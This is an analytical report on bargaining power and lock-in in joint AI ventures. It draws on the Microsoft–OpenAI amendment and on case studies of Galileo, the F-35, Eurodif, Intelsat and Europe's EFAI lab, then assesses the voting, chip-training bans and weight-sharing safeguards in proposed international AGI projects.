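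Legal risk is hard to separate from bargaining power, because the threat of a lawsuit was part of Microsoft's fallback. The timing supports legal risk more than any other explanation, since the dispute over the Amazon deal began in February and the amendment ended it in April. If Microsoft could have gained nothing in court, OpenAI could have gone ahead with Amazon without paying Microsoft for the release. Musk's lawsuit gave both companies another reason to settle the dispute, since jury selection began on the day of the amendment, but the new terms did not directly affect that case.

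The evidence for antitrust pressure is thin. Wes Miller, an analyst quoted by Foley, thought the amendment should help distract regulators worried that Microsoft was locking customers in. Such concern may have made exclusivity less valuable to Microsoft, but there is no mention of an order from a regulator in the court documents or company statements.

Microsoft may have needed exclusivity less. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become 'the next IBM.'* argues that it gave up the exclusive license voluntarily because it had launched three models of its own. This is probably partly right, but a company with good alternatives would normally demand a high price for giving up an exclusive right, and Microsoft instead accepted a cap that could cost it $97 billion. Better alternatives explain why it was willing to settle, but the terms it accepted are explained by Amazon.

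### What carries over to governments

Microsoft and OpenAI are American companies, and a court would enforce their contracts. OpenAI therefore had to negotiate its release from exclusivity, and Microsoft's shares were safe from renegotiation. A government that supplied the chips for a joint AI project would have weaker legal protection for both its exclusive rights and its shares, so it should expect its exclusivity to end sooner once the project finds another supplier.

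Microsoft also did well because it took rights that would outlast its importance as a supplier. OpenAI could get computing elsewhere within a few years, but Microsoft's license runs through 2032 and its stake in OpenAI has no end date. A government in the same position would do best to ask early for a copy of the model weights or for votes, while the project has no other source of chips. But votes in a treaty body are harder to value than shares, and a government could not sell them if it wanted to leave.

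The partnership was an easy case in one respect, because OpenAI became so valuable that both sides could give up something large and still gain far more than they lost. The Amazon deal was possible because any big cloud company was free to bid. In a project among governments, security rules would keep out most outside bidders, which would weaken a member that wanted to leave and protect existing suppliers from being replaced.

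The fate of the AGI panel should worry governments more than any other detail of this case. The October 2025 agreement gave outside experts a say over when the terms would change, but the April 2026 amendment removed the AGI clause entirely, according to The Next Web, so the safeguard lasted only six months. Microsoft and OpenAI could drop it because they were the only parties to the contract. Members of a joint project who want such a safeguard to last would need to give someone else the power to block its removal.

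## Case studies of governments: Galileo, the F-35, Eurodif, Intelsat and Europe's new AI lab

No group of governments has yet run a large AI project long enough for its members to fall out, so the nearest evidence comes from joint programs in satellites, fighter jets and uranium. Britain, Turkey and Iran each put money or work into a joint program and then lost most of the benefits they had joined to get. The United States gave up much of its control over Intelsat, an international satellite organization, and no member left.

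### Britain and Galileo

Galileo is the European Union's satellite navigation system, a counterpart to the American GPS. Anyone can use its open signal for free. A separate encrypted signal, the Public Regulated Service, is harder to jam, and only government-authorized users can receive it.

No official figure exists for what Britain spent on Galileo, because members pay into the EU budget as a whole. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Galileo System* (2021), a British minister said the country's share of that budget averaged 12.3 percent from 2014 to 2019. That share of a program costing about €10 billion would be €1.2 billion, or a little over £1 billion. British newspapers reported in 2018 that the government might ask for £1 billion back.

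The British company SSTL built the payloads for all of Galileo's satellites up to 2018, and Britain also hosted a back-up site for the system near Southampton.

After Britain voted to leave the EU, the European Commission offered it the terms open to any outside country, which included use of Galileo's encrypted signal. In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), Nick Ayling of the Ministry of Defence said British forces also needed "assurance", meaning enough technical knowledge to predict how the signal would behave in any circumstances. Without it, they could not rely on the signal to guide missiles. Britain also insisted on contracts for its companies and a seat at security meetings. A member of a joint AI project could similarly be allowed to use a model without knowing how the others trained it.

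In 2017 Britain and the EU agreed to leave the EU's space assets out of the exit bill. The UK government wrote in May 2018 that it had accepted the exclusion of these "sunk costs" because it expected to keep full access, and that the costs should return to the talks if the EU restricted that access. But the clause on participation ran only to the end of the EU's budget period in 2020, so Britain had no contract guaranteeing access after that.

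Britain threatened to stop technology transfers and build a competing system (Besch 2018, *A hitchhiker's guide to Galileo and Brexit*), but the threats didn't help much. According to de Selding, in *UK to EU*, the government told the Commission that excluding British companies would set Galileo back up to three years and €1 billion. A British system would have cost £3 to £5 billion over ten years, according to another ministerial answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, and the government set aside £92 million to study it. The full cost would have been three to five times the rough estimate of what Britain had paid into Galileo, and Britain could also go on using GPS. The Commission did not improve its offer, and the outside-option principle suggests that such a threat gave it no reason to.

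Britain was also short of time, because SSTL's skill was worth most to the others before anyone replaced it. In June 2018 the European Space Agency, which buys the satellites for the EU, went ahead with a new round of contracts on terms that shut out British companies. Rebecca Evernden of the UK Space Agency told the committee that Britain had only weeks to change this, because European companies were already forming teams to bid.

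On November 30, 2018, Prime Minister Theresa May announced that Britain would stop seeking access to the secure parts of Galileo (trade body ADS, *UK to explore alternatives to the EU's Galileo system*). In 2020, the government gave up its plan for a full rival system. Britain kept the open signal and whatever SSTL's engineers had learned.

Iptegrity's *Ground control to Mrs May* describes how the EU moved the back-up site to Spain. In 2021 the EU ordered its second generation of satellites from Airbus in Germany and Thales Alenia Space in Italy. Nobody has published an official figure for what the switch cost the others, and the €1 billion estimate came from a government that wanted the number to be large.

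Galileo is better evidence of what happens when a founding agreement has no exit clause than of a hold-up. Britain tried to negotiate exit terms after it had announced it was leaving the EU, when it had already helped pay for satellites in orbit. The EU did not use that spending to extract better terms from Britain, which had chosen to leave and had helped write the rules on outside countries while it was a member.

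### Turkey and the F-35

The F-35 is a fighter jet that the United States developed with eight partner countries. The partners paid part of the development cost, and their companies could compete for work on the jet. Turkey joined in 2002, contributed $175 million to development and planned to buy 100 jets.

In July 2019 Turkey took delivery of a Russian air-defense system, the S-400. American officials feared that Russia could use the system's radar to learn how to detect the F-35, and five days later they removed Turkey from the fighter program. Ellen Lord, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said that day that Turkish companies made more than 900 of the jet's parts and had expected more than $9 billion of work over the life of the program. She said moving that work to other suppliers would cost the United States $500 to $600 million in one-time engineering.

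The replacement cost was therefore about 6 percent of the value of the work. Assuming a 10 percent profit on $9 billion of orders, Turkish companies lost about $900 million, somewhat more than the break cost the Pentagon. Turkey also lost the jets. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan said Turkey had paid $1.4 billion toward them, and the US Air Force later bought eight that Lockheed Martin had built for Turkey.

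The low bill is a little surprising, because the F-35 can't fly without the parts Turkey made, and Turkey could in principle have done great damage by stopping deliveries overnight. But its leverage depended on surprise, and shrank with each part for which the program found another supplier. The Pentagon had begun looking for other suppliers months before Turkey's removal, and Turkish companies wanted to be paid for the orders they had. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in May 2020 that the program had found new suppliers for all 1,005 Turkish parts, though the new sources for 15 of them could not yet keep up with production. The Pentagon then let Turkish companies finish contracts that ran into 2022.

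Turkey kept its factories and trained workers, and Turkish Aerospace Industries, which had made F-35 fuselage sections, went on to build a Turkish fighter, the KAAN. The prototypes fly on American engines, so the United States can still use export licenses to restrict Turkey's alternative to the F-35. The owner of a data center full of American chips would be in a similar position.

### Iran and Eurodif

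France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden set up the company Eurodif in 1973 to run a plant in southern France that would enrich uranium for power stations. Sweden soon withdrew, and Iran, then under the Shah, took over its 10 percent share. Iran held this share indirectly, through a 40 percent stake in a French-Iranian company that owned 25 percent of Eurodif. Iran was to receive a tenth of the enriched uranium.

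Iran also lent $1 billion for the plant, according to a 1984 judgment by France's highest civil court. The loan went to the French atomic energy commission, and the French state guaranteed it. Iran lent about $180 million more in 1977.

After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government canceled much of the Shah's nuclear program and stopped paying Eurodif. Eurodif claimed damages and asked French courts to freeze what France owed Iran on the loan. Iran objected that a state's property is immune from seizure. The 1984 judgment allowed an exception for property used in the commercial dealings that gave rise to the claim. Iran's partners could therefore hold its contribution as security until Iran settled.

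The dispute lasted until 1991. France made a first repayment of $330 million in November 1986, while groups backed by Iran were holding French hostages in Lebanon. In total it repaid about $1.6 billion. This was more dollars than Iran had lent, but American prices rose about two and a half times between 1975 and 1991, so the repayment was worth a little over half the loan. Iran kept its indirect stake but never received enriched uranium. When it asked for some in the early 1990s, France replied that the contract had expired.

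The other members lost a customer for a tenth of the output, but the plant ran until 2012 without Iran, so they could clearly bear the loss. They may also have suffered outside the project, since Iranian officials have often cited Eurodif to explain why their country must enrich its own uranium.

Iran broke the contract first, which makes the case harder to judge, because a creditor that stops buying can't expect the same treatment as one that keeps its side of the deal. Still, the loan and the uranium were separate promises, and Iran's stake protected neither. Iran kept its shares throughout, but they gave it no control over where the uranium went, because the plant was in France and the French government decided what could be exported. The comparable asset in an AI project would be shares in a company whose chips and model weights are all in another member's country.

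### What set off the three breaks

A referendum, an arms purchase and a revolution ended these partnerships, though none of these events had much to do with the projects themselves. In the bargaining models described earlier, a partner's fallback matters more when outside events are likely to end the relationship. These cases suggest that governments face a serious risk of such events over the 10 to 20 years a large program lasts. Much of an AI project's equipment would be obsolete sooner than that, which somewhat limits what the partners could lose.

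In each case, the host or leading member kept the shared asset, and the departing member kept what it had at home. Britain had invested in the satellites, Iran in a French plant, and Turkey in tooling for a jet it could buy only from the United States.

### Intelsat

Intelsat's founding arrangement changed to the disadvantage of its strongest member. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. Members supplied capital and paid for what they used. In exchange, they got satellite service, a return on their capital, free access to the technical information, and the right to own ground stations in their own countries. COMSAT, a private company that the US government had set up for the purpose, managed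 the system.

Intelsat allocated votes according to use. Forethought puts the American share at 60.1 percent, with a floor of 50.5 percent. New members could together receive no more than 17 percent, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion as they joined. The two American figures don't quite fit each other, since reducing 60.1 percent by 17 percent leaves 49.9 percent. Other accounts usually give the quota of COMSAT, the American member, as 61 percent, which would leave 50.6 percent, close to the floor.

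The United States could therefore block anything but could not decide everything alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent of the votes, including some from Europe. For a few of these, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 percent, so if all three sided with the United States, the Europeans could only delay such a decision.

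The Europeans accepted these terms because they had no good alternative. They considered threatening to build a rival system but concluded that their technology wasn't good enough. They did obtain a promise that the United States would call a conference to negotiate permanent agreements. The talks began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 percent regardless of how much the United States used the system, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself over a transition lasting until 1979, and made it easier for members to set up regional systems.

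The United States gave up less than the drop from 60 to 40 percent suggests. Its share was already falling toward a floor of about 50 percent as other countries joined, so the new cap lowered it by only about 10 points more. Losing its guaranteed majority and the management contract mattered more.

Each Intelsat member had sunk money into ground stations on its own soil. A dish can point at another owner's satellite, but for some years nobody else offered a comparable service, so in practice the stations tied their owners to Intelsat. That dependence alone should have helped the United States. But a call from New York to Paris also needs a station in France, so every new station gave its owner something to withhold. The stations made each side more dependent on the other, and it's hard to see why that would shift so many votes in one direction.

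**American sunk costs.** COMSAT had raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before the 1964 agreements. By 1969 the satellites covered every continent, but they would have been of little use without foreign ground stations, so the United States now had more to lose if its partners left. However, the members had shared the cost of the system, and the early satellites lasted only a few years, so everyone would soon need new ones and American rockets to launch them. When France and Germany wanted a launch for their own satellite, Symphonie, in the early 1970s, the United States agreed only on condition that they did not use it commercially. Because its partners still depended on American launches, the United States was in a strong position during the talks.

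**The renegotiation clause.** The interim agreements obliged the United States to convene the conference, and required the permanent terms to protect members' investments and let every member contribute to policy. Forethought reports that American officials expected to end up with less after the talks, and had accepted this in 1964 in exchange for a quick deal. This explanation fits the timing and direction of the change better than either kind of sunk cost does.

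The clause alone can't explain the outcome, because it created a duty to negotiate, not a duty to accept 40 percent. If the talks had failed, the interim terms, which favored the United States, would have stayed in force. The clause probably worked because the United States wanted Intelsat to help win over developing countries during the Cold War, and clinging to a temporary majority would have undermined that aim. In Benjamin Klein's terms, the United States would have lost more in reputation than it could gain by going back on the deal.

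A similar clause might be less effective in an AI project, because a leader that expected little cooperation afterwards could drag out the conference while the interim terms continued. Members could reduce that risk by making the interim terms expire on a fixed date, or by having the leader's votes fall automatically each year until the members agree on new terms.

### Jointly funded supercomputers

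Europe already shares computing hardware on a modest scale. LUMI, a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, cost about €200 million over its planned life. The EU paid half, and a group of ten countries led by Finland paid the rest. Half of the computing time goes to researchers from across Europe, and the ten countries divide the other half in proportion to what they paid. Germany and the EU each paid half the cost of JUPITER, a much larger machine.

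A country such as Belgium, which helped pay for LUMI, can't move the machine, and Finland physically controls it. But the country's exposure shrinks quickly. If a machine works for five years and a country uses its share evenly, only 40 percent of its investment is still at risk after three years. Britain's exposure in Galileo didn't shrink this way, because it was paying for a secure signal that would start working only after it had left the EU.

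*EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission is offering companies €10 billion of public money to build seven centers, each with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips, and hopes to attract another €20 billion of private investment. The EU already has a network of 19 AI data centers. Its rules for the new ones allow it to restrict or exclude companies from outside the participating countries on security grounds, so an outside partner could end up in Britain's position.

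### The European Future AI Initiative

On December 2, 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. It is planned as a non-profit, open-science research lab for projects that are too long-term for private investors and need more computing power than universities have. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start.

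The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a press release from the French president's office, lists two main contributions:

- Private founding partners, including AMD, an American chip company, and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of a German retail group, have committed €800 million over five years. The initiative expects to start with more than €1 billion in all.
- The participating countries plan to provide 100 million hours of GPU time a year on public machines for five years.

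One hundred million hours a year would keep about 11,400 chips running day and night, roughly a ninth of the chips in one planned gigafactory. At H100 rents between late 2025 and September 2026, $1.96 to $3.28 an hour, the time would be worth $196 to $328 million a year. If the private partners pay in equal installments, they will contribute €160 million a year, or about $180 million. The countries' computing time may therefore be the larger contribution, although the chips in the public machines are not all H100s and the countries' stated plan to provide the time is weaker than a commitment.

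Suppose a country promises 20 million of those hours each year. After two years it has given 40 million, and the lab still needs the other 60 million. If the country is unhappy with the lab's direction, it can stop and give the time to its own scientists. If it had instead paid the same value in cash at the start, toward a cluster that the lab owned, it would have nothing left to withhold.

Several things weaken this advantage:

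- A country can give away only the hours it controls. On machines that the EU paid half of, the other half of the time is not the country's to withhold.
- Hours on different machines are not interchangeable. A large training run needs thousands of closely connected chips, so a country with one big machine can do the lab more harm by leaving than a country that offers the same number of hours on several small ones.
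- The lab could find replacements. Once the gigafactories open, it may be able to buy or borrow time there.

The arrangement could also reverse the hold-up problem. If the private partners pay early and the countries supply computing time year by year, the partners have the sunk costs, and a government could ask for changes to the research program before renewing its hours. Researchers who move to the lab take a similar risk. The partners could protect themselves by also paying in annual installments, or by asking each country for a year's notice before it withdraws its machines.

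LUMI runs on AMD chips and JUPITER on Nvidia's, so the lab will have to write software for both or favor one. Favoring AMD's chips would tie the lab to AMD, much as custom chips tie their users to the company that designed them.

The legal form will be a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, or EDIC, which the Commission has promised to help approve quickly. Three or more EU countries can apply to form one. Once formed, it has its own legal identity, and its statutes set out votes, contributions and how a member leaves. Eight countries are using the same form to share digital services for schools, according to the European Commission's *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium launches today to strengthen digital sovereignty in education*.

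The consortium did not yet exist at the launch, so the seven governments can still bargain over its statutes before they contribute anything, when, according to the theory, their position is strongest. The commitment to open science also means that a country would lose less by leaving, because it could still use whatever the lab published, as Britain still uses Galileo's open signal. It would lose its vote on future research and access to any results the lab withheld for safety or security reasons.

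### The cases compared

| Case | What the member put in | What it kept | What the others lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Galileo | Roughly €1.2 billion through the EU budget; payloads; a back-up site | The open signal, and SSTL's skills | A proven supplier; Britain claimed €1 billion and three years |
| Turkey, F-35 | $175 million for development; factories; by its own account $1.4 billion for jets | Factories and skills | $500–600 million to replace suppliers |
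| Iran, Eurodif | About $1.2 billion in loans; a 10 percent stake | The stake, and about $1.6 billion after a long delay | A customer for a tenth of the output |
| United States, Intelsat | Most of the early capital and technology | Up to 40 percent of the votes | Nothing; the allies gained votes |
| A country leaving EFAI (hypothetical) | Computing time, year by year | Its machines, and published results | Its share of future computing time |

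The first three rows are not a fair sample of joint programs. They are well documented because they ended in public quarrels, with parliamentary hearings, lawsuits and angry speeches. The other seven foreign partners stayed in the F-35 program, and Canada's companies kept winning work on the jet for years before its government decided to buy any. Twenty-seven countries stayed in Galileo. Even these counts exaggerate the risk of a partner leaving, because they come from programs listed only because one did. Programs like LUMI, whose members have mostly shared their machine without conflict, rarely attract case studies.

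The cases also miss losses that happened without a public dispute. A government that accepts a smaller share because leaving would be worse has reason to present the new terms as a success, and a government that feared such treatment may never have joined. The cases are therefore reasonable evidence of what a break costs, but nearly useless for estimating how often breaks happen or how often members give way without one. A better estimate would start from a full list of the joint programs that governments signed in some period, such as all the European Space Agency's optional programs since 1975, and compare each member's share and votes at signing with those ten years later.

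## Proposed international AI projects: which members would be locked in

Intelsat's founders agreed on their votes when only one of them could build the satellites, and some researchers want a similar arrangement for AI. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought, contains a draft treaty for a US-led project to build AGI, defined as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Forethought presents the plan as unfinished and expects many details to be wrong, but the plan is specific enough to work out what each kind of member would have at stake.

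### Votes, costs and machines in Forethought's plan

The plan has nine founders. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany have companies that the chip industry depends on. Members would pay into the project in return for equity, and countries would vote in proportion to their equity.

| Group | Equity | Share of costs (estimate) | Share of computing power on its territory |
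|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 58% | 50% |
| Eight other founders | 15% | 17% | 50% |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% | 26% | None |
| Every country in good standing | 10% | None | None |

The estimates assume that the investors cover the last 10 percent in proportion to their equity, and they add up to 101 percent because of rounding. The eight smaller founders would pay about a sixth of the costs and host half the machines, while later investors would pay a quarter and host none.

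Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Forethought explains in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) that limiting other countries' influence to a few decisions makes the plan more feasible and less bureaucratic. Those decisions, which include constraints on the alignment target, the release of model weights and changes to the treaty, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds (six) of the nine founders.

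The founders' consent matters more than the two-thirds vote. Companies get no votes, and the project would sell the 23 percent in stages. If only equity already held counts, the United States would start with 52 of at most 77 voting points, or 67.5 percent. It could then pass a major decision by itself until other countries had bought more than one of the 23 points. The consent rule would let any four of the other founders stop it, but that rule appears only in the plan's summary. The draft treaty requires only two thirds of the votes.

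### A ban can tie standard chips to one customer

Members would promise not to use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train any model without the project's approval. About 100,000 H100s could do that much arithmetic in nine or ten months, running at 40 percent of their top speed. Under this rule, a cluster that any leading developer could rent today would have only one lawful customer for its largest training runs, the project.

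In the printing-press example, this would be like removing the second publisher by law. The hypothetical data center in the first section was worth $12 billion within the project and $8 billion to a second AI developer, so partners could seize at most $4 billion. Suppose the second developer may no longer train large models there, but would pay $5 billion for the site to run finished ones. Partners could then seize up to $7 billion. With equal bargaining power, the host loses $1.5 billion even though the data center itself has not changed.

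The ban could also raise *R*, what the other members can achieve without the host. Owners of campuses that other developers no longer need for training would compete for the project's business, so the project could replace a host more easily.

This effect is limited because running finished models already takes a great many chips, and demand from AI agents helped push up H100 rents in 2026. The ban would mainly remove the premium that customers pay for thousands of closely linked chips. A departing host may be hurt more by another rule in the draft, which would let only members buy chips at least as good as the H100. The host would keep its halls and power connection but could not refill the halls with such chips. If it also trained large models without permission, the members would cut it off from all AI-related trade.

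In the standard theory, owners of standard, short-lived equipment face little risk because they can find another customer and need only a short contract. Lewin-Solomons (2003), in *Market-induced Asset Specificity*, notes that in practice suppliers often feel exposed even when their investments are generic, and often most of all when their assets are short-lived. The paper attributes this to the market around the contract, since a generic asset protects its owner only if there is another buyer. AI chips are both generic and short-lived, but would have only one buyer for frontier training.

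Chicken farming offers some evidence of how having few buyers affects suppliers. American farmers build expensive barns to raise birds for processing companies, and many have only a few processors nearby. MacDonald and Key's *Market Power in Poultry Production Contracting* used a 2006 survey and found that farmers earned less where processors were more concentrated, an effect it describes as small but economically meaningful. A ban would go further than anything in their data, since it would leave only one frontier customer across all the member countries.

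A dominant buyer may demand more relationship-specific investment than the work needs because, according to *Asset Specificity and Hold-up in Franchising and Grower Contracts*, suppliers with more to lose from dismissal will behave well for less money. A project could do the same by requiring cooling systems or custom chips that suit only its models.

### The lead country

Five years after the start, the United States would probably be in the strongest position. Little of its contribution would be stranded, because half the machines would be on American soil. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the development, so most of the know-how would stay with American firms. The other members would also keep needing American-designed chips and American licenses to import them.

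American AI companies would lose more. Those without a contract would no longer be allowed to train their largest models and would be left with clusters built for that purpose.

The draft's terms are interim, and final ones are due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. A similar clause led the United States to accept a smaller vote in Intelsat. But the draft doesn't specify what happens if talks on the final terms fail, so the interim terms would presumably continue, and the country they favor could wait. By then the other members would already have paid most of their share of the costs. If AGI already existed, they might also have little future cooperation to offer in return for better terms.

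### A supplier of chip-making machines

The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the machines that print circuit patterns on chips. Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China* reports that no other company supplies the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. TrendForce's *USMCA enters annual review* says the machines need regular calibration, replacement parts, software updates and repairs after delivery, and that other firms probably could not fully take over this work on high-end equipment.

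Suppose two members each agree to contribute 100. One pays the whole amount in the first year. The other delivers machines worth 80 at the start, then parts and service worth 5 a year for four years. After two years the members renegotiate the terms, and the project returns 180.

If the member that paid cash leaves, the return is still 180, because the project has already spent the money. The payer has no fallback, so the surplus formula gives it 0 + ½(180 − 0 − 180) = 0, and it has to rely on the treaty and its partners' goodwill. If the machine supplier leaves, the machines work less well and the return falls to, say, 120. The supplier can sell its remaining service elsewhere for 10, so it gets 10 + ½(180 − 10 − 120) = 35. All of its leverage comes from the service it has not yet delivered, worth 10, and none from the machines, worth 80.

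By the fifth year the project would probably be buying its third or fourth generation of chips, and it would need ASML about as much as it did at the start. But Dutch leverage would work slowly, because chips already in the data centers would keep running if ASML stopped servicing the factories that made them. Stopping service would also hurt chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and reduce ASML's own revenue.

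Joining could cost the Netherlands some of this leverage. Forethought wants supplier countries to promise chips to the project and refuse sales to countries that break its rules. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* suggests that countries outside a leading project could threaten to withhold chip-making components to get access to its weights. That threat is less likely if the project includes the whole supply chain. The Netherlands would therefore do best to settle its voting rights and its access to the models before it promises to keep supplying.

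The United States may also try to decide whom ASML can serve. The MATCH Act, which American lawmakers introduced in April 2026, would ban the export to China of an older type of machine that ASML still sells there. It would also restrict servicing, and the United States could act alone if its allies refused to go along (van Gerven, *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*, 2026). Up to $9 billion in sales is at stake (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026), and the Netherlands could face sanctions if it does not comply (TrendForce, *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing*, 2026).

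*Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026) reports that the Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November. The government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The dispute suggests that both governments regard continuing service as valuable, and that a supplier would have less leverage over a US-led project than its market position implies.

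Taiwan, whose factories make most advanced AI chips, would have at least as much leverage as the Netherlands but no founder's vote. Forethought does not include it among the founders, to make it easier for China to join, though Taiwan could still invest later.

### A host of data centers

If the eight smaller founders shared their half of the computing power equally, each would have about 6 percent of the project's total. Losing one host would slow the project but not stop it. The project might also give the foreign sites less important work, because training one model across distant data centers is inefficient. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites an experiment in which a small model trained 1.7 to 2.3 times slower that way. If the United States kept the large training runs and its partners ran finished models, a host would be easier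 to replace.

After five years, aging would have caused most of the loss a host originally faced. The $5.6 billion of equipment in the 200-megawatt campus described earlier would be worth about $0.9 billion if it lasts six years, and nothing if it lasts five. The building, cooling and power connection, which cost $2.6 billion together, would have kept much more of their value, provided someone could lawfully put new chips there.

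The project would then have to decide where to install its next chips. A host with spare electricity could bargain well, especially if other members' grids were full. If the host had none to spare, the project might move elsewhere.

Nicita and Vatiero argue in *The 'fundamental Transformation' Reconsidered* that sunk investment can strengthen an investor's bargaining position, drawing on the economist Avinash Dixit's 1980 work on how companies discourage competitors from entering a market. A host that has already spent $2.6 billion will keep operating at any price that covers its running costs and beats its best alternative. A new host would agree to build only if it expected to recover the whole $2.6 billion, so the project can't easily find a cheaper site. This helps the host only while empty campuses are scarce, and a ban on training outside the project could leave some empty.

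### A country that gives mainly money

A country such as Norway, with a large investment fund but no chip company the project depends on, could buy some of the 23 percent set aside for later investors. It would be the most exposed kind of member, because its money would already be spent, the machines would be in other countries, and it would not have a founder's vote.

Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue. If the project raised that much, each percent of equity would cost about $11 billion. The later investors would pay about $256 billion in total, and the average smaller founder would pay about $21 billion, roughly 8 percent of New Zealand's annual output.

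An investor that buys in stages keeps some leverage, because it can refuse the next payment. But another country's money would work just as well, so a refusal matters only if few others can pay. That might be true at $11 billion a percentage point, since few governments could find such sums quickly.

The investor's return would depend on decisions that need only a simple majority. The draft's list of major decisions omits profit payments and the prices of AI services, so the United States could decide both alone. It could reinvest all the profit or sell AI cheaply to its own companies without taking away anyone's shares. Iran similarly kept its stake in Eurodif while others received the benefits.

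### A country that gives mainly researchers or data

Belfield suggests that Britain and Canada could contribute AI talent, and recalls that they did something similar in the Second World War, when they gave research and some scientists to the American atomic bomb project. They had no part in the project's decisions. Once the scientists' knowledge had transferred, the United States no longer needed its partners, and they could not get access to the bomb.

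With a ban on top of that transfer, researchers who returned home could not lawfully train models above the limit, so their home country would get less from their skills. They could still build smaller models or do safety research. Their pay might also fall, because offers like Meta's depend on several labs competing for the same people.

Forethought lists a ban on their citizens working for American AI projects among the threats that other countries could make. The threat would be strongest in the first year or two, before the project had learned most of what those people knew. By the fifth year, it would matter only if they were still producing new methods and AI had not taken over much of that work.

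As described earlier, the owner of a data archive would lose bargaining power after training, while the owner of live data would keep it. The ban would weaken both, because no second frontier developer could offer to license their data.

### Three other proposals

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that only one international body be allowed to develop advanced AI. It suggests limiting training elsewhere to 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Forethought's limit. A thousand H100s could reach that in about a month, for roughly $2.3 million at September 2026 rental prices, so the limit would affect owners of quite modest clusters.

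MAGIC would work at one highly secure site in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore. Its scientists would face prison for revealing secrets, and non-compete clauses would keep them out of similar projects after they left. Researchers who returned home would therefore be unable to use much of what they knew. Members would share the benefits equitably, regardless of what they contributed. This rule would protect weak members if it held, but it would also give everyone less reason to contribute. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside political feasibility and do not say how members would vote or leave. They also consider a network of fewer than ten labs, which would put some assets in members' own countries.

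Belfield's version is a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies, modeled on the F-35 program. It would give allies less formal power than Forethought's plan, because the American government would make the decisions and probably only notify or consult the others. The computing clusters would be in the United States and protected by American security.

It would, however, put less of an ally's money at risk. Members would commit to one generation of chips at a time and decide every year or two whether to fund the next. After a training run, the project could sell or transfer the used chips to licensed organizations in member countries. Standard chips keep perhaps a third to two thirds of their value after two years, so an ally that received a fair share of them would keep part of the value of its investment. Belfield also thinks the allies could withhold chip-making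 equipment, talent and energy and build a project without the United States, but accepts that this threat is doubtful because the East Asian allies depend on American defense.

Under Belfield's proposal, chip companies would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to it. Other developers would fall behind even without a legal ban on outside training, so a host would again be left with one frontier customer.

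Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to investors worldwide. A government that disliked a company's direction could sell its shares at the market price. Partners would gain little by threatening that government alone, because the dispute would not carry over to whoever bought the shares.

Selling would not protect a government from a threat to all shareholders, because the share price would fall first. Suppose it owns 5 percent of a $1 trillion company, and investors come to believe there is a one in five chance that the host country will take half the company's value. The stake would fall from $50 billion to $45 billion. To reduce this risk, Bostrom wants the host country to promise not to nationalize the company, impose special taxes on it or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom also expects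 wide ownership to help, because rich and powerful Americans would lose money if their government broke the promise.

Shares protect a member's money better than its say over the AI. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote and others a thousand. If one share in every thousand carried a thousand votes, the holders of those shares would have just over half the votes. An investor could own nearly all the profits and still be outvoted on every decision about the alignment target, and a member that sold its shares in protest would lose the votes it had.

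### Whether split weights, switches and vetoes protect members

Forethought proposes dividing control to guard against the United States taking over. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder part of the key, and six founders would have to agree to unlock them. All the founders' leaders would have access to switches that shut down the data centers. The table shows whether these safeguards, and some from the other proposals, would raise a member's *S* or lower the others' *R*.

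| Safeguard | Member's *S* | Others' *R* if one founder breaks away | Others' *R* if four founders do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split weights, six of nine pieces needed | No change | No change | Falls |
| Switch that any founder can use | No change | Falls sharply | Falls sharply |
| Switch that needs six founders | No change | No change | No change |
| Consent of six founders | No change | No change | Falls, for major decisions |
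| Tradable shares | Rises to the sale price | No change | No change |
| Used chips, or a copy of the weights | Rises | No change | No change |

None of Forethought's safeguards raises *S*, because one piece of an encrypted model is useless by itself. Six of the eight smaller founders could unlock the weights without the United States if they also had the encrypted file, which would give them a fallback as a group. But the project has to unlock a model to run it. Once a working copy is in an American data center, the United States may no longer need the other pieces, unless the copy stays inside sealed hardware that even its owner can't read.

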